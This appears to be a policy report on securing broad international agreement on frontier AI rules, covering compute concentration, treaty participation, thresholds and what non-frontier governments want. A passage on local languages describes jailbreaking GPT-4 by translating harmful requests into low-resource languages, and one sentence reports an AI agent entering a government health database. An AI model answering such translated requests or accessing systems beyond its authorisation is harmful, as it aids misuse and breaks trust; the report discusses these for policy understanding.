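# Winning broad international agreement on AI rules: governments without frontier AI, AI ministers and summits

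## Who builds frontier AI, who does not, and what it means to agree

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 these models write software, work through hard problems in mathematics and science, and act for hours without a person checking each step. A few companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China, but the benefits and accidents reach every country. Since November 2023 governments have met repeatedly to agree on rules for these models. Most of those attending were non-frontier governments, meaning that their countries have no company building frontier AI. There are around 190 non-frontier governments, so an agreement that leaves most of them out is not broad.

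### Where the models and the machines are

The UN's figures come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025. The experts serve in a personal capacity, as the United Nations (2026) stressed when it released their preliminary report in July. According to the panel, 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers is in the United States, 15% is in China and 10% is elsewhere. Model development is similarly concentrated. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so the two countries together accounted for 88%. Private firms made 91% of all notable models. Companies therefore make most of the decisions about safeguards and release dates, and a foreign government that wants to influence those decisions has to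 go through the companies or through the American and Chinese governments.

The 75% figure covers only the machines that researchers know about, and it counts them by location, so a cluster that an American company runs abroad counts for the host country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)*, which drew on a dataset of 500 systems, had already reported about 75% in April 2025, and it found that the performance of such machines was doubling every nine months. The shares may well have changed since. The rough size is enough for diplomatic purposes, though, and two countries have about nine tenths of the total, according to UN News (2026).

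Most countries, including many advanced economies, also lack people who could check a frontier model, according to the panel. They depend on systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context", but they are still exposed to the risks. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an AI agent from the American company OpenAI had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia is rich and has a capable civil service, and poorer countries have far less capacity to respond. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in November that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace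 capacity to respond* (2026).

### Who has had a part in the rule-making

The standard figure for exclusion is 118 countries. It comes from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group working under the UN secretary-general. The group took seven AI initiatives from outside the United Nations and checked which countries were party to each:

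- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 118 that were party to none included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. None were in the Western group.

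The figure of 118 partly reflects the group's choice of texts. One of the seven is a G7 statement, so only G7 members could score seven out of seven, and they did. The group also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, in which nearly every country had a voice. If the sample had included those, hardly any country would have counted as an outsider. The omission also suited the group's case, since it went on to recommend a larger role for the UN. Still, the figure is a fair measure of exclusion from the places where richer countries had been setting terms among themselves.

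Much has changed since 2024, but in July 2026 the scientific panel repeated the same figure of 118 countries that had joined none of the sampled initiatives. All 193 UN members had seats at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month, a first for an international AI forum according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The two frontier powers have also been recruiting other countries. In June, 34 other countries joined the United States in a joint statement on AI, and in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a Chinese-led AI organisation. Adding these newer initiatives to the sample could lower the figure of 118 but not raise it, because countries that had joined an earlier initiative would still count as having joined one.

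Interest in AI has grown faster than membership. By Gill's count, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017. The Center on International Cooperation cites a second UN count, in which 128 of the 194 General Debate statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The two counts probably cover slightly different sets of speeches, but if the older figures are comparable at all, nearly all of the increase has come since 2022.

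Only 75 UN members were party to any of the seven initiatives in 2024. Even if all 75 were among the 128 speakers who mentioned AI in the 2026 debate, about fifty of those speakers must have represented countries that the advisory body had found outside all seven. A speech commits a government to very little, though, and the speaker may just as easily be asking for computing power as warning about losing control of the technology.

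### Declarations, treaties, standing bodies and summits

News coverage uses "agreement" for several things. A declaration is a text that governments endorse politically but that does not bind them legally. Its sponsors may negotiate it with everyone present, or publish a finished text that any government can join, which is called open endorsement. A treaty is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that consent to it.

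A standing body is an organisation that keeps working between meetings, with members, staff and usually a budget. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, is one, and China wants its World AI Cooperation Organization to become another.

A summit is a meeting of leaders or ministers that may produce a declaration, a treaty, a new body or nothing at all. The AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi form a series, each with a different host, whereas a one-off conference has no planned successor.

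Many texts fall between these types. The organisers of the Bridgetown summit in Barbados planned no negotiated outcome. The meeting closed on 23 November 2026 with a "call to action" on AI safety, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The secretary-general, António Guterres, used it to press for a global framework for managing AI risks. Gill had said of the proposal beforehand, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation"; countries could draw on it to build their own safety institutions.

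### From attending to enforcing

Buy-in is a government's commitment to an agreement, and it comes in degrees. From roughly the least demanding to the most, a government can attend a meeting, endorse a declaration, sign a treaty, ratify it, contribute money, pass a national law and enforce that law.

A government can take part in international talks on AI while opposing global governance of it. In September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

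A government that endorses a declaration publicly supports a position. By 20 November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier AI models, according to Global Issues. No court can enforce the call against those that signed it.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a good example of the difference between signing a treaty and ratifying it. Signing announces an intention to join, but a party is bound only when it ratifies, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of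 Europe (2026) had announced on 15 May.

The convention is therefore not in force. According to a statement on the website of Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from countries such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom. A waiting period of at least three months then follows.

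There are fewer examples of paying. The United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, with a non-binding declaration in December 2025. On 1 July 2026 the State Department said it expected to fund three projects, at between $1 million and $50 million, for a system to speed shipments of chips and minerals, with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs service. None of that money is for overseeing AI models. Guterres has put forward a Global Fund on AI to help countries that lack computing power and skills, but it was still only a proposal when the scientific panel mentioned it that month.

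The EU is furthest along on legislation. Its AI Act dates from June 2024 and applies across its 27 member countries. The Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but by then, as Tanner and colleagues describe, the EU had postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, so regulators could not yet enforce them.

These steps are ranked by how much a government has given up or taken on. Governments do not always take them in order, and they can skip the middle ones. The EU passed its law three months before signing the convention and almost two years before ratifying it. The American offer of money followed a non-binding declaration.

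### What a count of signatures leaves out

Participation in the convention has shrunk at each step from negotiation to ratification. All 46 Council members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, including Argentina, Australia, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The EU acts for its 27 members, so 31 parties could sign. In two years, 21 have signed and one has ratified. Announcing "21 signatories" would be accurate, but the treaty currently binds no one.

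A government's policy can also change after it signs. The United States signed the convention on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it, and two years later Kratsios was warning the Security Council against global governance. China neither negotiated the convention nor signed it. These two countries hold about nine tenths of the computing power, but the United States has reached only the third of the seven steps and China has not started.

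The convention lets each party either apply its main chapters directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Norway chose the first option when it signed, and Ukraine chose the second. The EU declared that it would apply the main chapters to companies through its AI Act. The other 18 signatories had filed no declaration by October 2026. Private firms make nine in ten notable models, so this choice largely determines what the convention could do about frontier AI, but the list of 21 signatories does not show which option each one chose.

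An organiser can still use the count to see which governments to ask for the next step, and a government that has publicly endorsed a text will find it a little more awkward to refuse.

### The main meetings, November 2023 to November 2026

The calendar has become crowded. Five of these meetings fell within five weeks in the summer of 2026.

- November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom
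- May 2024: AI Seoul Summit, South Korea
- February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris
- July 2025: World AI Conference, Shanghai
- February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi
- 15–17 June 2026: G7 summit, Évian, France
- 25–26 June 2026: Pax Silica summit, Washington
- 6–7 July 2026: first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva
- 7–10 July 2026: AI for Good Global Summit, Geneva
- 17–20 July 2026: World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, Shanghai
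- 23 September 2026: UN Security Council briefing on frontier AI risk, New York
- Early November 2026: summit hosted by President Emmanuel Macron, France
- 23 November 2026: Special Summit on AI Safety, Bridgetown, Barbados

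## Deciding whose agreement a rule needs

An organiser should work out whose agreement a rule needs before drawing up the guest list, because a count of signatures is of little use until the organiser knows this. The answer differs from rule to rule. One government can make a company test a model before releasing it, but no two governments, however powerful, can know what AI systems are doing to banks and hospitals in the rest of the world.

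### Five rules and the governments they depend on

Testing models before release requires agreement from the fewest governments. The state that hosts a developer can order the company not to release a model until inspectors have tested it, and people abroad benefit without their governments signing anything. A ministry in Nairobi, though, has to trust the results without checking them, and testers in California may never try the model in Swahili. Foreign governments have good reason to ask for the results or for a place on the testing team, but the testing goes ahead even if they get neither.

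Incident reporting needs agreement from the most countries, because the people who notice the damage are usually not the people who built the model. A developer can report what appears in its own logs, but it may never learn that somebody used a downloaded copy for a fraud in Manila. The bank there will tell its own regulator, if anyone. Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD, told a session in New Delhi in February 2026 that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most critical safety infrastructure to build now, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). A partial scheme is still worth having, and it improves as more countries report. But the gaps will mostly be in low-income countries, which have very few incident response teams.

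Limits on training can start with the host states but do not last unless nearly every other country joins. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. They guess that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the United States and China that was not enforced elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years.

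A rough calculation shows why the rest of the world matters. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. A thousand of them would therefore take 29 days to reach 10^24 operations. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's stock at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. If a tenth of that is outside the United States and China, other countries have two million, enough for about two thousand forbidden runs of this size at a time. Such runs would be small by the standards of late 2026, but better algorithms keep increasing what a run of a given size can produce.

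This is why Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Inspectors would need access wherever there is a data centre. Remote checks, using technology such as chips that meter their own use, might one day replace many of these inspections, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the technology is not yet good enough for a treaty.

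A rule on liability for cross-border harm needs agreement only from the developer's host state and the states that want protection for their citizens. Suppose an American company's model causes losses in Ghana. Ghana can make the developer liable by law and a Ghanaian court can award damages, but the company's money is in the United States. The claimant collects only if an American court enforces the judgment, or if the company has assets in another country whose courts will seize them. Ghanaians lose nothing if Togo stays out of the agreement. Large markets have an advantage because companies keep offices and bank accounts there, within reach of local courts.

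Shared standards can begin with a few big markets, because companies like to build to one specification and each later adopter makes it more useful. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, argued in New Delhi that countries need compatible standards so that companies don't face different compliance costs in each one. Her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, warned at the same session that standards have no practical effect in a country with no agency to enforce them, so wide adoption alone may not achieve much.

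### The case for stopping at two

A simple argument against inviting everyone to agree on a rule that acts on developers or chips is that the United States and China have about nine tenths of the computing power. Poleg, charting data up to August 2026, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

A small group can also change its rules quickly. Scher and colleagues propose that an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, run their agreement so that fewer parties have to approve an amendment. They expect almost every other state to follow, either to gain security and access to AI or because of sanctions. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, oppose a central regime but accept part of this reasoning. They argue that on military AI, no broader consensus is possible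 until the United States and China agree, and arrangements with more countries have less common ground.

The argument assumes that the two governments will make a deal. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Leaving out the other 190 governments shortens the talks but does not remove the rivalry between these two.

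Even with a deal, developers could move. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips Robins et al., Carnegie Endowment, June 2026) estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. On those figures, a company should be willing to pay double the American price for power to open a year sooner. The United Arab Emirates and the United States share the top of the report's ranking, largely because big projects move fastest there. The report measured permits and grid connections, not AI rules, but a rule that delayed a training run by a year would presumably give companies a similar reason to leave.

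The two powers have a good answer to relocation because a data centre abroad still needs chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that states in a chip agreement withhold the best chips from any "compute haven", a country that attracts developers by leaving them unregulated. That would require cooperation from the chip-making countries and hardly anyone else, so relocation justifies adding only a few supplier countries to the deal.

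Open-weight models are harder to contain. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can run and alter them, and no government can recall the copies. The United States and China could still stop the next release, since most of the developers are American or Chinese. But they cannot police how people use existing copies in Nigeria or Brazil, which need their own laws and investigators for that.

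The two countries' share may not last either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", a group of countries other than the United States and China, could pool enough computing power to build frontier models within a few years, though it concedes that keeping up would take much more investment. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in countries other than those two. That count is generous because it includes people who moved to California long ago.

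Another objection is about legitimacy, since governments may resist enforcing rules that two rivals wrote without them. Even close allies are uneasy about the present lack of global governance, which Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called an "enormous risk" in November (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). Kerry and colleagues want poorer countries to have more access to standards bodies, partly so that the standards suit their needs. Excluding countries is unfair to them, but this is the weakest of the objections about effectiveness, because exclusion does not reliably make a rule fail. Central bankers from about a dozen rich countries wrote the first Basel rules on bank capital in 1988, and more than a hundred countries went on to adopt them.

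Of the five rules, only incident reporting needs wide membership from the first day. Training limits will need it within a few years if the estimates above are even roughly right.

### Depth against breadth

Adding members to an agreement usually has a drawback. The classic account of the problem is a 1996 article by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* It responded to scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that most states keep most of their treaties and blamed breaches more on vague wording and lack of capacity than on bad faith. The Chayeses concluded that helping states comply works better than punishing them.

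Downs and his co-authors agreed that states keep their treaties but rejected the conclusion drawn from this. They argued that states comply largely because they sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty's depth is how far it moves states from what they would do without it. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement. Reluctant governments may then stay away because of both the greater demands and the stronger enforcement.

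In an invented example, ten governments differ on how long a minimum testing period they would accept before a model's release. The most willing would accept ten weeks, the next nine, and so on down to one. All ten would sign a uniform rule of one week, but only one would sign a rule of ten weeks. Multiplying signatories by weeks gives a crude measure of what a treaty achieves, and both rules score 10. Uniform rules of five or six weeks score highest, at 30, but lose four and five governments respectively.

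Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off appears only when a treaty sets the same level for everyone. If each of the ten governments promises its own maximum, all of them sign and the score is 55. The Paris climate agreement works roughly this way, since each country sets its own target. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had themselves suggested avoiding the trade-off in 1998 by starting with the keenest states and admitting others later, so that the reluctant ones do not write the first draft.

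Gilligan's reply helps with AI only where countries' contributions add up. Incident reports add up, so a country that sends only a few of them does no harm. But if a developer can move to the country that requires only one week of testing and release its model worldwide from there, longer testing periods elsewhere don't make up for the short one. The outcome then depends on the lowest promise, so a score of 55 means very little.

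Some lawyers would combine the two approaches. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention with a wide scope and specific obligations only where states already converge, though such obligations are shallow by the 1996 definition. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* similarly proposes a general treaty on principles and procedure, with separate protocols on the urgent problems. The general treaty can then be broad while each protocol is as deep as its members want.

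### The Council of Europe convention as a test

The negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention faced this choice openly and chose broad participation. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the talks from interviews with participants. The European Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few would join. This position was easy for them to take because the EU's own AI Act would bind them anyway.

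The main fight was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them unless a government opted out. The United States, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. The Americans largely won, and the treaty let governments opt in to covering companies.

The roles were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the agreement to cover it in order to keep out governments such as China's, which could not then join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to include national security, and the final text exempts it.

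In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatures, though only the EU had ratified the convention. The signatures cover almost all of Europe, because fifteen European states signed for themselves and the EU signed for its members. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye are the only Council of Europe members not covered.

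The only signatories from outside Europe are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, all of which took part in the negotiations. No African state has signed. Uruguay was the last of the five to sign, in September 2025. The four signatories since then are Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe.

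The concessions won four important signatures, from the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, but none of the four has ratified the treaty so far. The American administration that had asked for the opt-in left office four months after signing, and the weaker clause is still in the treaty. This is the risk of making concessions in return for a signature, since the country may never ratify.

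The one ratification also fits the 1996 argument. EU officials knew during the talks that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention, so the only party to ratify had to change very little. The convention has only a vague duty to report and no strict criteria for enforcement, according to lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird cited in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*.

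It is early to call the treaty a failure. The Council's cybercrime convention, which had the same five-ratification rule, opened in November 2001 and took 31 months to enter into force. The AI convention had been open for 25 months by October 2026. The United States ratified the cybercrime convention in 2006, and dozens of countries outside Europe have joined it.

A more demanding text might have done no better. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* draws a comparison with the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which many states have joined, none of them nuclear-armed. That treaty is demanding and has fairly broad membership, but its members had no nuclear weapons to give up.

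### What other governments can withhold

Non-frontier governments have more to bargain with than their share of computing power suggests, but they have very unequal amounts of it.

A few governments without frontier AI supply the hardware it depends on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that almost all AI computing power flows through a single chip foundry in Taiwan. The foundry depends on lithography machines that only one Dutch company makes, and South Korean firms produce much of the memory. If any of these governments stopped exports, frontier development would slow everywhere within months. An embargo is so drastic that it is hard to use as a threat. It would ruin a national champion, and Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence. Suppliers are more likely to get results by setting conditions for joining a chip agreement than by threatening an embargo.

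The EU, Japan, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom are large markets, so they can threaten AI developers with penalties of varying severity. They can refuse entry to a model that has not passed a test, fine its developer, or ban one use and allow the rest. They are also big customers, and a health service or tax office can write safety conditions into a contract without waiting for a treaty, and often without a new law. Large markets have more influence when they act together against outsiders, as the members of the ozone treaty did when they restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

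Some smaller states can use their land and electricity to gain leverage. Companies pay heavily for speed, so a government that can offer a site, power and a quick permit can attach conditions, such as access for inspectors. This leverage is greatest before construction. The owner cannot easily move a finished data centre, but by then the government also depends on the taxes and jobs it provides. Even before construction, a neighbour with a faster grid connection can weaken the government's position by offering looser conditions.

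Most small states have none of these things, but they do have a vote at the UN and incident reports that others need. Teo acknowledged in New Delhi that small countries cannot set the rules for systems that come from elsewhere. Singapore has responded by becoming good at testing, so that larger governments want its help.

Votes count for most when states pool them. A two-thirds majority in the UN General Assembly takes 129 votes if all 193 members vote, so 65 can block it. The African group has 54 members and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11, together just enough to block a vote. The Assembly cannot bind a developer or its government, but it can refuse to endorse or fund a new UN body.

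A regional bloc changes a small state's position most when the bloc can make law. Malta has about half a million people, but a company that breaks the AI Act there faces rules that cover a market of 450 million. ASEAN has around 700 million people and has set up an AI Safety Network. But ASEAN works by consensus and cannot pass laws for its members, so a company can still offer Cambodia and Vietnam different terms. Deo told the New Delhi session that the network would need permanent institutions, money and staff.

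Host states can retaliate by cutting off access to their developers' models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how, on 12 June 2026, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A country whose economy runs on American models has to consider the risk of such an order before it closes its own market. Digital Watch's newsletter pointed out that cut-offs also damage trust among allies and encourage them to build alternatives. Cut-offs therefore hurt the United States too, though less than they would hurt a small country with no substitute.

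### Three ways to count two-thirds of the world

Treaties often take effect only when enough states have joined, but the threshold can depend on something other than the number of states. The Paris climate agreement required at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of the world's emissions. An AI treaty might require states that together hold two-thirds of the world's computing power, and the table shows which coalitions would reach that share.

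The American and Chinese shares of computing power are Epoch AI's figures for May 2025. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch's data, puts the EU below 5% and everyone else at 5%. The shares of GDP are rounded from International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025 at market exchange rates, and the shares of population are rounded from UN estimates for the same year. A coalition needs 67% to pass.

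| Coalition | Computing power | GDP | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 26% | 4% |
| United States and China | 90% | 43% | 21% |
| United States, China and EU | 90–95% | 61% | 27% |
| United States, China, EU, Japan and United Kingdom | over 90% | 68% | 29% |
| China, India, African Union, ASEAN, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Brazil | under 25% | 29% | 70% |
| Every country except the United States | 25% | 74% | 96% |

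If the threshold is measured by computing power, the United States meets it alone and no group of countries can meet it without the United States, so China's signature doesn't affect the result. To require both countries, a drafter would have to set the threshold above 85%, the share held by all countries other than China.

The United States would keep its veto despite large errors in the data, since it needs only a share above one third. Its ability to pass a rule alone is less secure, because it would lose that ability if its true share were nine points lower. This is possible, since researchers do not know about every machine. The measure is also a loose proxy for frontier development, because frontier companies do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, as You points out.

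By GDP, the two frontier powers, the United States and China, fall well short. They also need the EU and two more sizeable economies, such as Japan and the United Kingdom. All other countries together fall short too, with 57% of world GDP. This measure suits rules that work through market access, because those rules depend on buying power.

By population, the United States has little weight, but China and India together have 35%, enough to block any coalition that leaves both out. The passing coalition in the table includes about 70 governments but less than a quarter of the computing power. It could run a useful incident-reporting system but could not force an American company to do any testing.

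A treaty could require both two-thirds of computing power and two-thirds of population. Adding the United States to that coalition of about 70 would meet both thresholds, with at least 90% of computing power and 74% of population. These thresholds would give the United States a veto, as well as China and India if they acted together. But a training limit that two governments could have started on their own would be delayed until dozens of parliaments approved it.

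## What governments without frontier AI want, and what to offer them

A treaty that needs the approval of dozens of parliaments has to give their countries something in return. The broadest evidence of what governments want comes from a UN consultation held in the first half of 2026, ahead of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building is help with the skills, computing power, data and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI.

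### How far to trust the ranking

Anyone could take part, and organisations and individuals sent in 1,532 written submissions before the portal closed on 30 April, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue. Officials also held regional and virtual meetings. The General Assembly had already set seven themes: safety; capacity-building; the social and economic effects of AI; compatibility between national rules; human rights; transparency and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. On the form that the OECD (2026) filled in, respondents could choose up to four of these as "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity".

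A government could therefore choose both capacity-building and safety, and many may have done so. If 90 out of 100 governments had chosen capacity-building, it would rank ahead of safety whether 85 or only ten had chosen safety. Tanner and colleagues report the ranking but not how far apart the options were. The respondents also selected themselves, and governments were a small minority of them. Even if all 193 UN members had replied once each, they would have sent only 13% of the submissions.

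Each body said on the form what it would work on, which is not quite the same as what worries it most. A ministry with nobody who can test a frontier model has little to contribute to testing, so it might leave safety out even if it is alarmed. Developing countries have also asked for money and technology in UN talks on almost every subject since the 1960s, so the result is not very surprising. An organiser should still take it seriously, because the decision to sign belongs to governments rather than to the charities and companies that put safety first.

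### Computing power and skills

More than 150 countries have no AI computing hub, according to International Telecommunication Union figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* reports that Africa's first public-sector AI cluster is at the University of Cape Town, and that African researchers pay far more for computing power than researchers in rich countries.

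Few of these countries need enough computing power to train a frontier model. In a brief on capacity-building published on 22 November 2026, the UN's scientific panel said a country can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build its own (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). The panel found that an open language model can be adapted at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

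Renting eight H100 chips at $3 an hour each costs about $17,500 a month, and salaries and data will usually cost more than that. The panel thought data had the highest reuse value of all these investments and was getting the least money, so a donor who pays only for chips is probably paying for the wrong thing.

Renting is politically risky, though, because the owner of the machines can withdraw them. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues more broadly that spreading AI through private investment deepens the world's reliance on infrastructure from richer countries. Owning a cluster reduces this dependence but doesn't end it, because the chips still come from abroad and are out of date within a few years. A share in a regional cluster is probably the most sensible compromise for a small country that trusts the neighbour hosting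 it.

Skills are cheaper than chips but take longer to build up. In 2024, 59% of UN members had no national AI strategy, including 84% of the least developed countries, according to the UN secretary-general's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Many countries that do have a strategy lack a clear plan for carrying it out, the report notes. It also praises a German training course for officials, saying that over 87% of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". That figure is hard to interpret, since governments, not individual graduates, implement national strategies.

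Training also fails when the people trained move abroad. The secretary-general suggested incentives for graduates to stay and ways for emigrants to help from abroad, but neither is likely to match a salary in London or San Francisco. According to Digital Watch, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank recommended at a session in New Delhi in February that officials from developing countries join large technology companies in exercises that attack a system to find its weaknesses. These exercises would teach officials what they need for incident reporting, the rule that depends most on their countries.

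Some critics doubt that governments should be asking for more AI. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* objects to the assumption that access is always good and that a lack of it is a deficit to make up. ITU reported a milder point from Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital technology. He said in Geneva that people want better jobs, health care and schools, and that AI is only a tool for getting them. An offer based on what a clinic or farm service needs will be easier to defend at home than one based on a set quantity of chips.

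### Models that work in local languages

The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's innovation network (UNIN), reports that the panel found large gaps in performance in many underrepresented languages. The panel also found that users can get round a model's safety protections more easily in some of these languages, so a model that refuses to help with a crime in English may help in another language. It recommended test sets written with native speakers, so that a government can see how a system performs for its own people.

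A 2023 experiment shows how the protections fail. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. For 79% of the requests, at least one of the four translations got a harmful answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The English originals worked less than 1% of the time. Developers have improved their models a great deal since then, but the panel still reported the weakness three years later.

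One reason is that safety work covers few languages. Most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages, and developers seldom do safety training outside English, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, so this is close to an admission by the developers themselves.

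Users of these languages also pay more. UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* puts the cost at up to five times that of equivalent use in English. This is partly because developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, and their software tends to split text in less common languages into more tokens.

An organiser can use this demand because meeting it helps both sides of the consultation. Anyone with a translation program can exploit a gap in Zulu, even someone in Ohio who doesn't speak it, so closing the gap protects Americans too. Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* recommends presenting the problem as a matter of safety and national interest as well as fairness. Closing these gaps depends more on native speakers than on chips. Masakhane, a network of African researchers that began in 2019 without funding, is building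 tools for 50 of the continent's most widely spoken languages.

Local testing finds a model's faults, but the developer has to fix them. A company has little commercial reason to retrain a model for a language with few paying customers, so an offer of local testing should include a duty on developers to respond to the results by a fixed date.

### A voice, compensation and a way to cut systems off

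Governments want a voice in the rules partly because whoever designs the tests decides what counts as safe. A speaker in the United Nations transcripts argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks people measure and which languages they evaluate. Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives* finds that current benchmarks contain Western assumptions about safety. Testers in California will probably think of bioweapons before mobile-money fraud, though the fraud would matter more to most Kenyans this year.

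Giving governments without frontier AI a say in decisions costs donors almost no money, but it reduces donors' control. Seats at a consultation are easy to give, but these governments value votes much more, whether on how to spend a fund or on which risks a shared test must cover. A few such votes might persuade more governments than another round of speeches.

Compensation matters most to small states because they are the least able to collect damages from a foreign company. The treaties on oil spills from tankers are a precedent. Under the 1992 liability convention, a ship's owner is liable without proof of fault, up to a limit, and owners of larger tankers must carry insurance. Victims sue in their own country, and courts in the other member states enforce the judgment. A separate fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, covers much of the damage above the owner's limit.

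An AI version of the 1992 oil tanker treaties could require developers to carry insurance and pay into a compensation fund in proportion to their revenue. But proving which model caused a loss is much harder than proving which tanker spilled the oil. The United States also never joined the tanker treaties, preferring its own law, and an AI fund without American developers would have very little money.

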